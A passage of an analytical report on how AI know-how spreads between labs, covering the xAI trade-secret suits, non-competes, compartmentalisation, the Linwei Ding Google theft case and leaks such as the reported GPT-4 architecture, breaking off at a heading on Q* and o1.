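OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. To rule on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. On 24 February 2026, Judge Rita Lin decided that xAI's allegations would not. xAI might have had a case against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI and had described no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Lin noted that a company could otherwise become liable whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job.

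Lin gave xAI until 17 March to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six more months to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training, which Li understood well. It said OpenAI wanted the secrets of Grok 4, the model that xAI had released that July. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without a chance to amend.

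xAI had to show that OpenAI induced Li to break his duty of confidentiality. But a candidate can describe his past work without revealing secrets, by talking about published results, the kinds of problem he solved and his own part in solving them. An employer that asks about it is therefore not asking him to break that duty. Lin regarded such questions as a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The result might have been different if a recruiter had told Li to bring code, or if OpenAI had made the job conditional on it.

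Li might still have revealed something secret without being pushed, but xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI's engineers knew or suspected this. At most, xAI had described a company passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

The ruling seems legally right to me, but it leaves a large gap. A lab that interviews twenty people from a competitor and asks each of them about recent work will learn something about that competitor's priorities, even if every candidate is careful and the lab hires none of them. Lin decided only that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not make OpenAI liable. She did not decide whether Li took or disclosed any secrets. OpenAI says it never acquired any xAI secrets.

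After the dismissal, xAI gave notice in July 2026 that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses. In its opening brief, xAI argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

That July, OpenAI was also sued by Apple over trade secrets. OpenAI later alleged that one of its own former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Both companies' claims are also only allegations.

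### The case against Xuechen Li

xAI had sued Li separately in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, illegal access to computer data, and fraud. He was one of the company's first engineers and resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says that he then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. Li denies wrongdoing.

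On 2 September Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. For at least a few weeks, the order worked much like a non-compete clause. California doesn't enforce those, but a judge imposed this restriction because of evidence that Li had taken files.

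OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so Li never worked there. That protected xAI's secrets but weakened its separate lawsuit against OpenAI, because OpenAI could hardly have used the knowledge of someone it never employed.

Li said the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Anything he revealed in the civil case could therefore help prosecutors. Judge Lin ruled that he had to answer xAI's questions but could invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the civil suit was still going on.

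### Proving that a lab used a secret

Even if a case like xAI's reached trial, the plaintiff would struggle to prove that a stolen method had ended up in a competitor's model. Software companies have sometimes proved copying by showing that a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as their own, but a language model's answers rarely show which training recipe produced it. Beck Reed Riden adds that even the companies that build these models don't fully understand how they work.

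A company can support a claim of theft by showing that a competitor developed something implausibly fast. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of founding a competitor with stolen code. The new company demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the hardware chief's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The competitor also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most other companies put it elsewhere. In 2019 a judge found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction.

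This argument is much weaker against an established AI lab, which has a working model, thousands of experiments under way and a new release every few months. If its model suddenly improves at mathematics, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a recruit, a published paper or the lab's own research. So the lack of court judgments against AI labs is poor evidence that secrets don't move between them.

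### Non-competes and paid waiting periods

A *non-compete* clause bars a leaver from working for competitors for a fixed time. The employer doesn't have to prove that she took or used anything. This makes it far stronger than trade-secret law against someone who carries everything in her head.

California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompete clauses since 1872, except for people who sell a business. Since 2024 its law has also covered contracts that employees signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, therefore have to keep their staff in other ways, such as by offering shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years.

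English courts enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind bound some of its British staff with non-competes and paid them while they waited. Six months was common for people who worked on Gemini, and some senior researchers had to wait a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to get out of their non-competes. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the former employer compensates them.

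In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes, which it estimated covered about 30 million American workers. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The rule would have changed little for most of the leading American labs, because they are in California, which already bans non-competes. It might have mattered more to researchers in New York or Boston, where employers can still enforce reasonable non-competes.

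How much a wait protects depends on how far ahead the leaver's knowledge is. Suppose she has information that the new employer would otherwise obtain $L$ months later, and that she has to wait $W$ months before starting. If the new employer catches up by one month in every month she waits, the lead she brings on her first day is

$$\max(0,\; L - W).$$

If a researcher's old lab is three months ahead and she must wait six months before joining a rival, she brings nothing new, because her new colleagues have already known it all for three months. If the lead is twelve months, what she knows is still six months ahead of them. Redwood Research estimates that inside access is worth about 2.5 months. If that is roughly right for a lab that is behind, a six-month wait is more than enough for most of what a typical leaver knows, and a year is excessive. The longer wait makes sense only for the few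 people who know about a project that nobody else has started.

In both cases she keeps her tacit skill, which will hardly fade in six months at home. A follower that hired her mainly for her judgement loses six months of her work but gets nearly everything else it wanted. Her old employer pays her not to work, and the field loses half a year of an experienced researcher's work.

Non-competes also work badly across borders. The agent researcher Yao Shunyu could leave OpenAI in California for Tencent without waiting, and an English court would struggle to enforce a waiting period against someone who had moved from London to Beijing. Waiting periods therefore restrict people who join another British or American lab more reliably than people who go to China, the opposite of what many American and British officials would want.

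### The effects of restricting movement

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known argument for California's refusal to enforce non-competes in a 1999 article on high-technology districts. In the 1970s Silicon Valley and the Route 128 area around Boston were both centres of the electronics industry, but Silicon Valley then pulled far ahead. Earlier writers had credited its open culture, and Gilson thought the law had produced much of that culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there tended to stay with one company. In California they could leave for a competitor, and employers adapted to losing some know-how to other companies and gaining some from them.

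The theory rests on a comparison of two places that also differed in their universities, their investors and the kinds of computer they made. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of it with monthly employment data and found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which points towards state law rather than something peculiar to Silicon Valley. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

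A 1985 change in Michigan law provided something closer to an experiment. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but its legislators repealed the ban as part of a broader antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. Nobody had lobbied for the change, so it was probably not a response to existing trends in the labour market. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to track job changes among inventors in Michigan and in other states that did not enforce non-competes. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to the others. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow specialities and for those with skills specific to their employer.

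The effect on inventors who had signed a non-compete must have been larger than eight per cent, because that figure also covers inventors who hadn't. Patent records also miss anyone who moved and never patented again. Even so, most of the people who would have changed jobs evidently still did. If AI researchers behave similarly, a waiting period does more to delay moves than to prevent them. Specialists, who were held back most in Michigan, are also the people a follower would most like to hire.

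Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that Michigan's shift to enforcing non-competes drove some inventors to states that still refused to enforce them, and that inventors with the most-cited patents were especially likely to leave. Britain may face a similar problem, since a London researcher who resents a year's wait can sign her next contract with a California employer.

Employers argue that they will spend less on research if competitors can get the results by hiring their staff. Some evidence supports this. Jeffers (2024) found that when American states made non-competes easier to enforce, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, but fewer people founded new companies in those industries. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that stricter enforcement reduced patenting over the following decade, although companies that can retain their staff may keep more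 inventions secret instead of patenting them.

I find the investment argument unconvincing for leading AI labs, which have made some of the largest research investments in history in a state where any employee can join a competitor the next day. Free movement can also produce new labs such as Anthropic. Under a one-year non-compete, its founders would have spent most of 2021 waiting, and some might have given up. Free movement also lets staff credibly threaten to leave if they think their lab is behaving recklessly.

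Security is a better argument for restriction. If a method makes dangerous capabilities cheaper to develop, a six-month delay may give a lab or a government time to prepare, even if it slows innovation. None of these studies measured that benefit. Achieving it would also require restrictions on the people most likely to take the method somewhere dangerous, whereas ordinary non-competes mostly keep researchers from joining a nearby competitor.

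### Limiting what each employee knows

Labs that can't stop people from leaving can limit what they know through *compartmentalisation*, which means giving staff access only to the information they need for their own work. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a practice it called "tenting". While the company was developing its first reasoning model, staff admitted to the project had to check that a colleague had also been admitted before discussing it with them in the office. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each of its most important efficiency gains.

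Labs also control access to files. According to its complaint against OpenAI, xAI restricted Grok's code and its data-centre specifications to a small group, required extra identity checks for cloud storage and monitored unusual downloads. Such controls help a company prove in court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. If Li did upload all of the source code, they are less reliable at stopping someone who already has access.

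Compartments make research harder because people often solve a problem with something they happened to hear from another team. A group of 100 researchers contains

$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

pairs who could talk freely. If the lab divides them into five closed groups of 20, only 950 pairs remain, or 19% of the total. A leaver then takes about a fifth of the secrets instead of all of them, but the lab has also ruled out four-fifths of the possible conversations. Most of those would have been useless, and managers can still pass on important results. Nobody can know in advance which ones to pass on, though, and two groups may unknowingly run the same expensive experiment.

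The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows the benefit and the risk of sharing information within a secret project. The army wanted to limit scientists to what their own work required, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded it to allow fairly open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of young technicians there who solved three problems in nine months while running calculations without knowing their purpose. After he got permission to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in three months. These figures are his recollection, and the technicians' added experience may explain some of the improvement. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with access to much of the work at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

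Some secrets are harder than others for an AI lab to keep from its own staff. Restricting knowledge of pre-training improvements would slow down the lab's most expensive runs, because so many people need to know about the improvements. A lab can hide a post-training method from most of its staff fairly easily, by letting a small group develop it and giving everyone else only the finished model. But any member of that group can still take the method to a competitor.

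## Prosecuted theft of files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while setting up a business in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. The case is the best-documented theft of AI know-how so far, because prosecutors had to explain in public what he took and what he planned to do with it. They produced no evidence that anyone had built anything from the files.

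### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most labs use to train AI, run efficiently in its data centres. The job also gave him access to documents about the rest of Google's supercomputing system. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged trade secrets into seven categories. Some cover the chips Google designs for itself, called tensor processing units (TPUs), including their instruction sets, the specifications of their main components and the machines that hold them. Others cover Google's GPU machines, the software that divides work among thousands of chips, and a network card called a SmartNIC that moves data quickly between machines.

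Together the documents described how Google links thousands of chips into one computer that can train a large model. None of the seven categories covered a model's weights, training data or training recipe.

Google logged transfers of files from its network to outside storage. To avoid attention, Ding copied the contents of documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, he did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, although the theft charges stop at 17 April 2023.

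Accounts of how much he took differ. Prosecutors cited more than 1,000 files in the indictment, and later 1,255 documents totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages. That may refer only to the 105 documents that prosecutors presented at trial as trade secrets, which would then average about 20 pages each. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports 14,000 files, which is probably the number of pages.

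### The Chinese start-ups and the discovery

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company that wanted to make software to speed up machine learning. According to the emails, the chief executive had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding went to China in late October 2022, stayed for five months and helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

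Zhisuan joined MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator, which agreed to invest in return for a 7% stake. On 24 November 2023 Ding, a mid-level engineer at Google, presented the company to investors in Beijing. On one slide he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a platform with tens of thousands of AI chips, according to The Wire China. Five days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's 10,000-chip platform, with the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then adapt it to China.

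On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but did not mention the earlier uploads. That week, a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at his California office so that he would appear to be at work. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

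Google found out about the investor presentation around 29 December. Its staff searched his network history only after that, and discovered the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. In March a grand jury indicted him on four counts of theft (US Department of Justice, *Indictment*, 2024). A superseding indictment in February 2025 raised the total to 14, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of documents.

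### Fourteen convictions, then seven

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors argued that Ding copied files as his business needed them. When potential investors asked for more technical detail, he uploaded more Google documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers replied that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, and Google had already published some of the information in patents. Some documents had no confidentiality marking, while one item marked confidential was a cartoon. On 29 January, the day after closing arguments finished, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

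Judge Vince Chhabria had doubts about the espionage counts. He had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese state or knew that it would. Their best evidence was that he had planned to help two state-controlled organisations with a supercomputer and custom chips, and had applied to a government talent programme, promising to improve China's computing infrastructure. All of this evidence dated from the last four months of 2023, but the charged uploads had ended in April.

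Prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the same documents from the cloud to his own computer in December 2023, and said the download was part of the same crime. Chhabria thought that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the December download as a theft.

In June the judge upheld Ding's theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. In his view, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" but had not intended to give it any secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*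 (2026). He called it a rare case in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime, according to Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026).

The acquittal therefore depended heavily on dates. If Ding had written in 2022, while he was copying the files, about selling to state organisations, the espionage convictions might well have stood, even though the files and what a Chinese company could have done with them would have been the same.

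Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him, but reports differ on the amount. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500, and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

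Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department wants to reverse the espionage acquittals. Because the jury had found him guilty of espionage, an appeals court could restore those convictions without a new trial. But the department would have to show that a reasonable jury could have reached that verdict on the evidence, a standard The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes as demanding.

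On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company and three investment partnerships linked to it, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The sanctions freeze property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from making significant investments in the partnerships, according to a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Zhisuan probably had little left to lose, but MiraclePlus is an incubator with other start-ups to fund. Investors may now look more carefully at what founders have brought from previous employers.

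The State Department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft. This is the government's own finding and not a verdict, since Ding was the only defendant at the trial. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

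### What the theft achieved

Chhabria found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors focused on what Ding planned to do. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build.

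Both could be right, since the judge described what Ding did and the experts described what the documents made possible. The judge's finding matters more for measuring how far know-how spread, because even valuable documents don't speed up anyone's research if they stay in a cloud account. By the evidence at trial, closing this channel would not have delayed Chinese AI.

That conclusion could be wrong if somebody else saw the files. They were in Ding's account for more than a year and a half before the FBI searched it, and he spent several months of that time in China. His lawyers told the jury he had never transferred the documents or tried to sell them, and Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. But someone can read a document on another person's screen without leaving evidence a court could examine.

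The files may have helped Ding raise money if they supplied the technical details that investors wanted. But his job was probably more persuasive, and he didn't need to copy any files to tell investors that he worked on Google's supercomputers.

The files could give him knowledge outside his own work. An engineer who writes software for GPUs can explain much of that software from memory, but he can't recite the instruction set of a chip that other people designed. Because chip design was outside his work, he would also have struggled to use the TPU documents without hiring chip designers. Most of those documents would have been far more useful to a large chip company than to Zhisuan.

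### What else a firm would need

Zhisuan wanted to sell cluster-management software, which assigns tasks to chips and responds when a chip fails. An engineer could learn from Google's design documents how to divide that problem into parts and which difficulties to expect, but she would still have to write the code and connect it to different hardware. Google's system relies on Google's own machines, network cards and internal software, which a Chinese customer would not have.

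She would also need a large cluster on which to test the result, because many faults are rare on any one chip. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 GPUs had suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a start-up with 100 GPUs would have to wait

$$\frac{54}{419} \times \frac{16{,}384}{100} \approx 21 \text{ days}$$

for each interruption. It would take years to see as many failures as Meta's engineers saw in a fortnight, and some kinds appear only when thousands of chips exchange data at once. At $25,000 per chip, 10,000 GPUs would cost $250 million before the company had paid for a building or electricity.

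Large Chinese companies had such clusters, but they had less need of Ding's documents. In February 2024, researchers from ByteDance and Peking University published an account of training a model on 12,288 GPUs, including how they found faults and recovered from them. They must have done most of that work before Ding left Google. His claim that fewer than ten people could build such a platform was false. A company trying to catch up could also learn a lot about building one from the ByteDance paper for free.

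The TPU documents were harder to replace but also harder to use. A factory can't manufacture a chip from its specifications alone. Engineers first have to write the detailed logic, test it exhaustively and arrange billions of transistors on the silicon. They also need a compiler, a program that translates an AI model into instructions for the new chip. Even with an experienced team and unrestricted access to the best factories, Google took 15 months from the start of the project to get its first, much simpler TPU into its data centres.

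A Chinese company would not have had that access. American export controls have restricted foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers since 2022, and later rules restricted supplies of the fast memory those chips need. A company like Huawei, which already designed AI chips, could have compared Google's choices with its own and perhaps avoided some mistakes, but it would still have had to find a factory. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because the value came from the billions of dollars Google had invested, and each document was like one piece of a complex puzzle. The jury rejected that defence, but the argument is a fairly convincing explanation of why the theft produced nothing.

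### Four other cases

Four other cases from self-driving cars and computer chips help to show whether Ding's failure was unusual.

| Case | Material taken | Known use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski, Google to Uber, 2016 | Thousands of files on self-driving cars | Uber denied using Google's secrets | Guilty plea, 18-month sentence, then a pardon |
| Peter Kim, Broadcom to a Chinese start-up, 2020 | Documents on network chips for data centres | He kept them while working for the start-up; no known product | Guilty plea, eight months in prison |
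| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple, 2018 | Files from Apple's car project, including a circuit-board design | None known; police arrested him before he could start his new job in China | Guilty plea, 120 days in prison |
| Former TSMC engineers, 2023–2025 | Details of the company's 2-nanometre manufacturing process | Allegedly to help Tokyo Electron improve its equipment | Charged in August 2025; prosecutors sought up to 14 years |

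Levandowski was in a much stronger position than Ding because he had helped lead Google's self-driving project and joined a rich company with hundreds of engineers in the same field. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted taking one trade secret, an internal document that tracked the state of the project, to benefit himself and Uber. A competitor can learn from such a document which problems are still unsolved and where not to waste effort, and doesn't need a factory to use it. Yet Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without launching a driverless service.

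His case also shows that legal estimates of loss are a poor guide to the value of trade secrets. Levandowski accepted that the theft he admitted had cost Google up to $1.5 million. In 2018 Uber had settled a civil suit with Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, for shares worth about $245 million. The settlement covered far more than one document, and both sides wanted to end an embarrassing trial, so the value of the secrets could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

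Kim had worked at Broadcom for more than 20 years, and his new employer, a start-up, wanted to make competing chips. Of the four cases, his comes closest to combining stolen files with the tacit knowledge to use them. But if the start-up had made faster progress, nobody could have told how much came from the documents and how much from Kim's experience, which he was free to use.

Prosecutors charged two more Apple engineers, Jizhong Chen in 2019 and Weibao Wang in 2023. Wang had flown to China in 2018, hours after investigators searched his home. Some of the secrets described a car that Apple abandoned in 2024 without ever selling it.

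The TSMC case is the most worrying of the four if the allegations are true. Taiwanese prosecutors say an engineer left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes equipment for chip factories, and obtained confidential information from former colleagues. He allegedly wanted to improve his new employer's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for its 2-nanometre production lines. Tokyo Electron could have benefited without building a chip factory, because it already made the machines and employed people who could interpret the data. The company said it had found no evidence that the information reached outside companies.

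These cases suggest that stolen files are most useful to a company that already does nearly the same work. In AI, that would be a lab close behind the leaders, with its own large clusters and experienced staff. Such a lab could apply a stolen post-training method within weeks, whereas Zhisuan would have needed years and a lot of money to reproduce Google's supercomputer.

### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

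It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that theft rarely works. A theft appears in court only if the owner notices it, reports it or sues, and prosecutors think they can prove it. Careless thieves are more likely to get that far. Suppose that 100 careless people and 100 careful ones steal files, and that companies catch half of the careless and 5% of the careful. The careless would then make up

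$$\frac{100 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 0.05} \approx 91\%$$

of those caught. The numbers are invented, but any large difference in the chance of detection has the same effect. A judge who sees only the people who were caught will often find them disorganised.

Ding nearly got away despite being careless. Google had automated monitoring and human analysts, yet it missed a year of uploads. Even after it caught him with the December files, it did not find the earlier ones until it learned of his presentation in Beijing. If he had kept his business secret until he resigned, he would probably have flown out with all the files. Waymo also discovered the theft of its files partly by luck, when a supplier mistakenly emailed a Waymo employee a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's own.

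A company that notices a theft may prefer not to report it. Customers and investors learn from a prosecution that the company's security failed, and its engineers may have to explain in court why the stolen documents are valuable. The company can instead sue, or privately ask the thief's new employer to return the files.

Prosecutors then choose which cases to pursue. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the large share of prosecutions with a Chinese connection partly reflects what American officials look for. We can't use that share to estimate how much stolen AI know-how goes to China and how much to a competitor in San Francisco.

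People who carry a secret out in their heads will seldom be prosecuted, because they leave no logs or files to show a jury. It is also easier to convict the person who took the files than the company that received them. American prosecutors charged the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 over secrets from the memory manufacturer Micron, but a court eventually found it not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*. Its Taiwanese partner UMC had pleaded guilty in the same case and paid a $60 million fine.

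Arrests can also make theft look less effective than it would have been without them. The FBI took Ding's devices the day before his flight, and police arrested Zhang at an airport, so neither had much chance to use what he had taken. If they had been left alone for three years, one of them might have built something, though Ding's record gives little reason to expect it.

Hardware thefts that lead to a product may be easier to detect than those that don't. If a competitor sells a copied chip, the owner of the design can take it apart and compare it with the original, and a product that comes out implausibly quickly raises suspicion. Stolen training methods are much harder to detect in a finished model.

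Recent thefts are missing as well. Almost two years passed between Ding's first upload and his indictment. Peter Williams, an employee of an American defence contractor, stole eight secret techniques for breaking into computers between 2022 and 2025, according to the US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). If thefts from AI labs take as long to come to light, most of those from 2025 and 2026 are not yet in any court record.

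## Leaks, gossip and accidental disclosure

Know-how can also leave a lab without anyone changing jobs or stealing a file. Researchers talk to friends at other labs, employees confide in reporters, and companies publish the wrong files by mistake. A careless remark may reveal only the name of an approach that worked, but that can be worth millions of dollars to a competitor who doesn't yet know which approach to try.

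### What a hint is worth

Suppose that a follower wants its model to reason better and can think of $n$ ways to do it. Only one will work, all of them look equally promising, and each costs $c$ to test. If the follower tests them one after another until it finds the right one, it will run $(n+1)/2$ tests on average. If somebody tells it the answer, it runs only one. The hint therefore saves

$$\frac{n+1}{2}\,c - c = \frac{(n-1)\,c}{2}.$$

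If there are ten directions and each costs $5 million to test, the hint saves a follower that tests them one at a time an average of $22.5 million. If each test takes three weeks, the follower also saves about three months. A lab with enough chips could test all ten at once, and the hint would then save it $45 million but hardly any time.

Hearing that one direction has failed is worth much less, because it saves half a test on average, or $2.5 million in this example. Revealing all nine dead ends gives away as much as naming the right direction.

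Most real hints are worth less than the formula suggests. A hint saves nothing for a follower that is already testing the right direction or would have tried it first. Finding the direction may also be easier than carrying it out. A lab can know that its competitor rewards correct answers in reinforcement learning and still lack the problems, grading software and settings needed to make the training work.

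The hint may also be wrong. In this example, a false hint adds only half a test to the follower's work if the follower gives up after the first failure. But AI experiments often fail because of a bug or a bad setting, and a team that believes a competitor has succeeded may blame its own code and keep trying for months.

### Talk between labs

Researchers at the leading labs have many chances to pass on hints. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* describes researchers from rival companies who lived in the same group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers that might contain clues to the next breakthrough. Candidates who met Mark Zuckerberg at his homes during Meta's hiring campaign privately compared gossip. Axios describes the leading labs as a single, tightly connected ecosystem.

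Nobody has measured how much know-how moves between AI labs through informal exchanges, but there is good research on the steel industry. In 1987 the economist Eric von Hippel described how engineers at small American steel mills routinely helped engineers at competing mills with technical problems. They expected a favour in return, and they withheld anything that gave their employer an important advantage. If AI researchers behave similarly, they exchange a lot of moderately useful know-how and few of the most valuable secrets. A researcher at a lagging lab would also learn less than one at a leading lab, because she has less to offer.

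People can learn from gossip which published ideas to take seriously. In _The Q* hypothesis_, Lambert (2023) wrote that he had heard a lot "off the record" over the previous six months about process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. OpenAI had published a paper on such models almost exactly six months earlier, so the idea was already public. He presumably learned in private how much attention other researchers were giving it.

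Researchers at a lab in Hangzhou probably hear less of this gossip than those at one in San Francisco, so a talkative friend at a leading lab would be more useful to them.

### The design of GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or design. In June, the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined several smaller models. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), published for paying subscribers on 10 July, gave a much fuller account, which Patel and Wong said was based on many sources. Somebody then leaked the details of their report on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

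By this account, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-3. It was a *mixture of experts*, a network with parallel parts, only some of which are used for any given token. GPT-4 had 16 experts, each with about 111 billion parameters, and used two per token. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. The best support came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in a March 2024 speech that OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters.

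Anyone who knew the size could have guessed part of the design. To generate a token, chips have to read every parameter in use from memory. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token, at two bytes each, and produced 33 tokens a second would need to read

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 33 \text{ per second} = 66 \text{ terabytes per second}.$$

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes per second from memory. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for as little as six cents per 1,000 tokens. Patel and Wong explained that this was possible because most of the network was idle at any moment.

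Mistral's Mixtral, released five months after the report, also used two experts at a time. Mistral could have taken the design from published work, since Google researchers had published the same choice in 2020 and described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters in 2021. The leak may have given Mistral more confidence in the design, but there is no evidence that it did. Meta could read the same leak, but it did not use a mixture of experts. In July 2024 it released a 405-billion-parameter model that was about as good as GPT-4 and used its whole network for every token. Its researchers chose this design because they thought it would make training more stable.

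Patel and Wong did not think keeping GPT-4's design secret would protect OpenAI for long, because they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, ByteDance and several others to match the model soon. If they were right, the leak can't have saved those companies much time.

### Q* and o1

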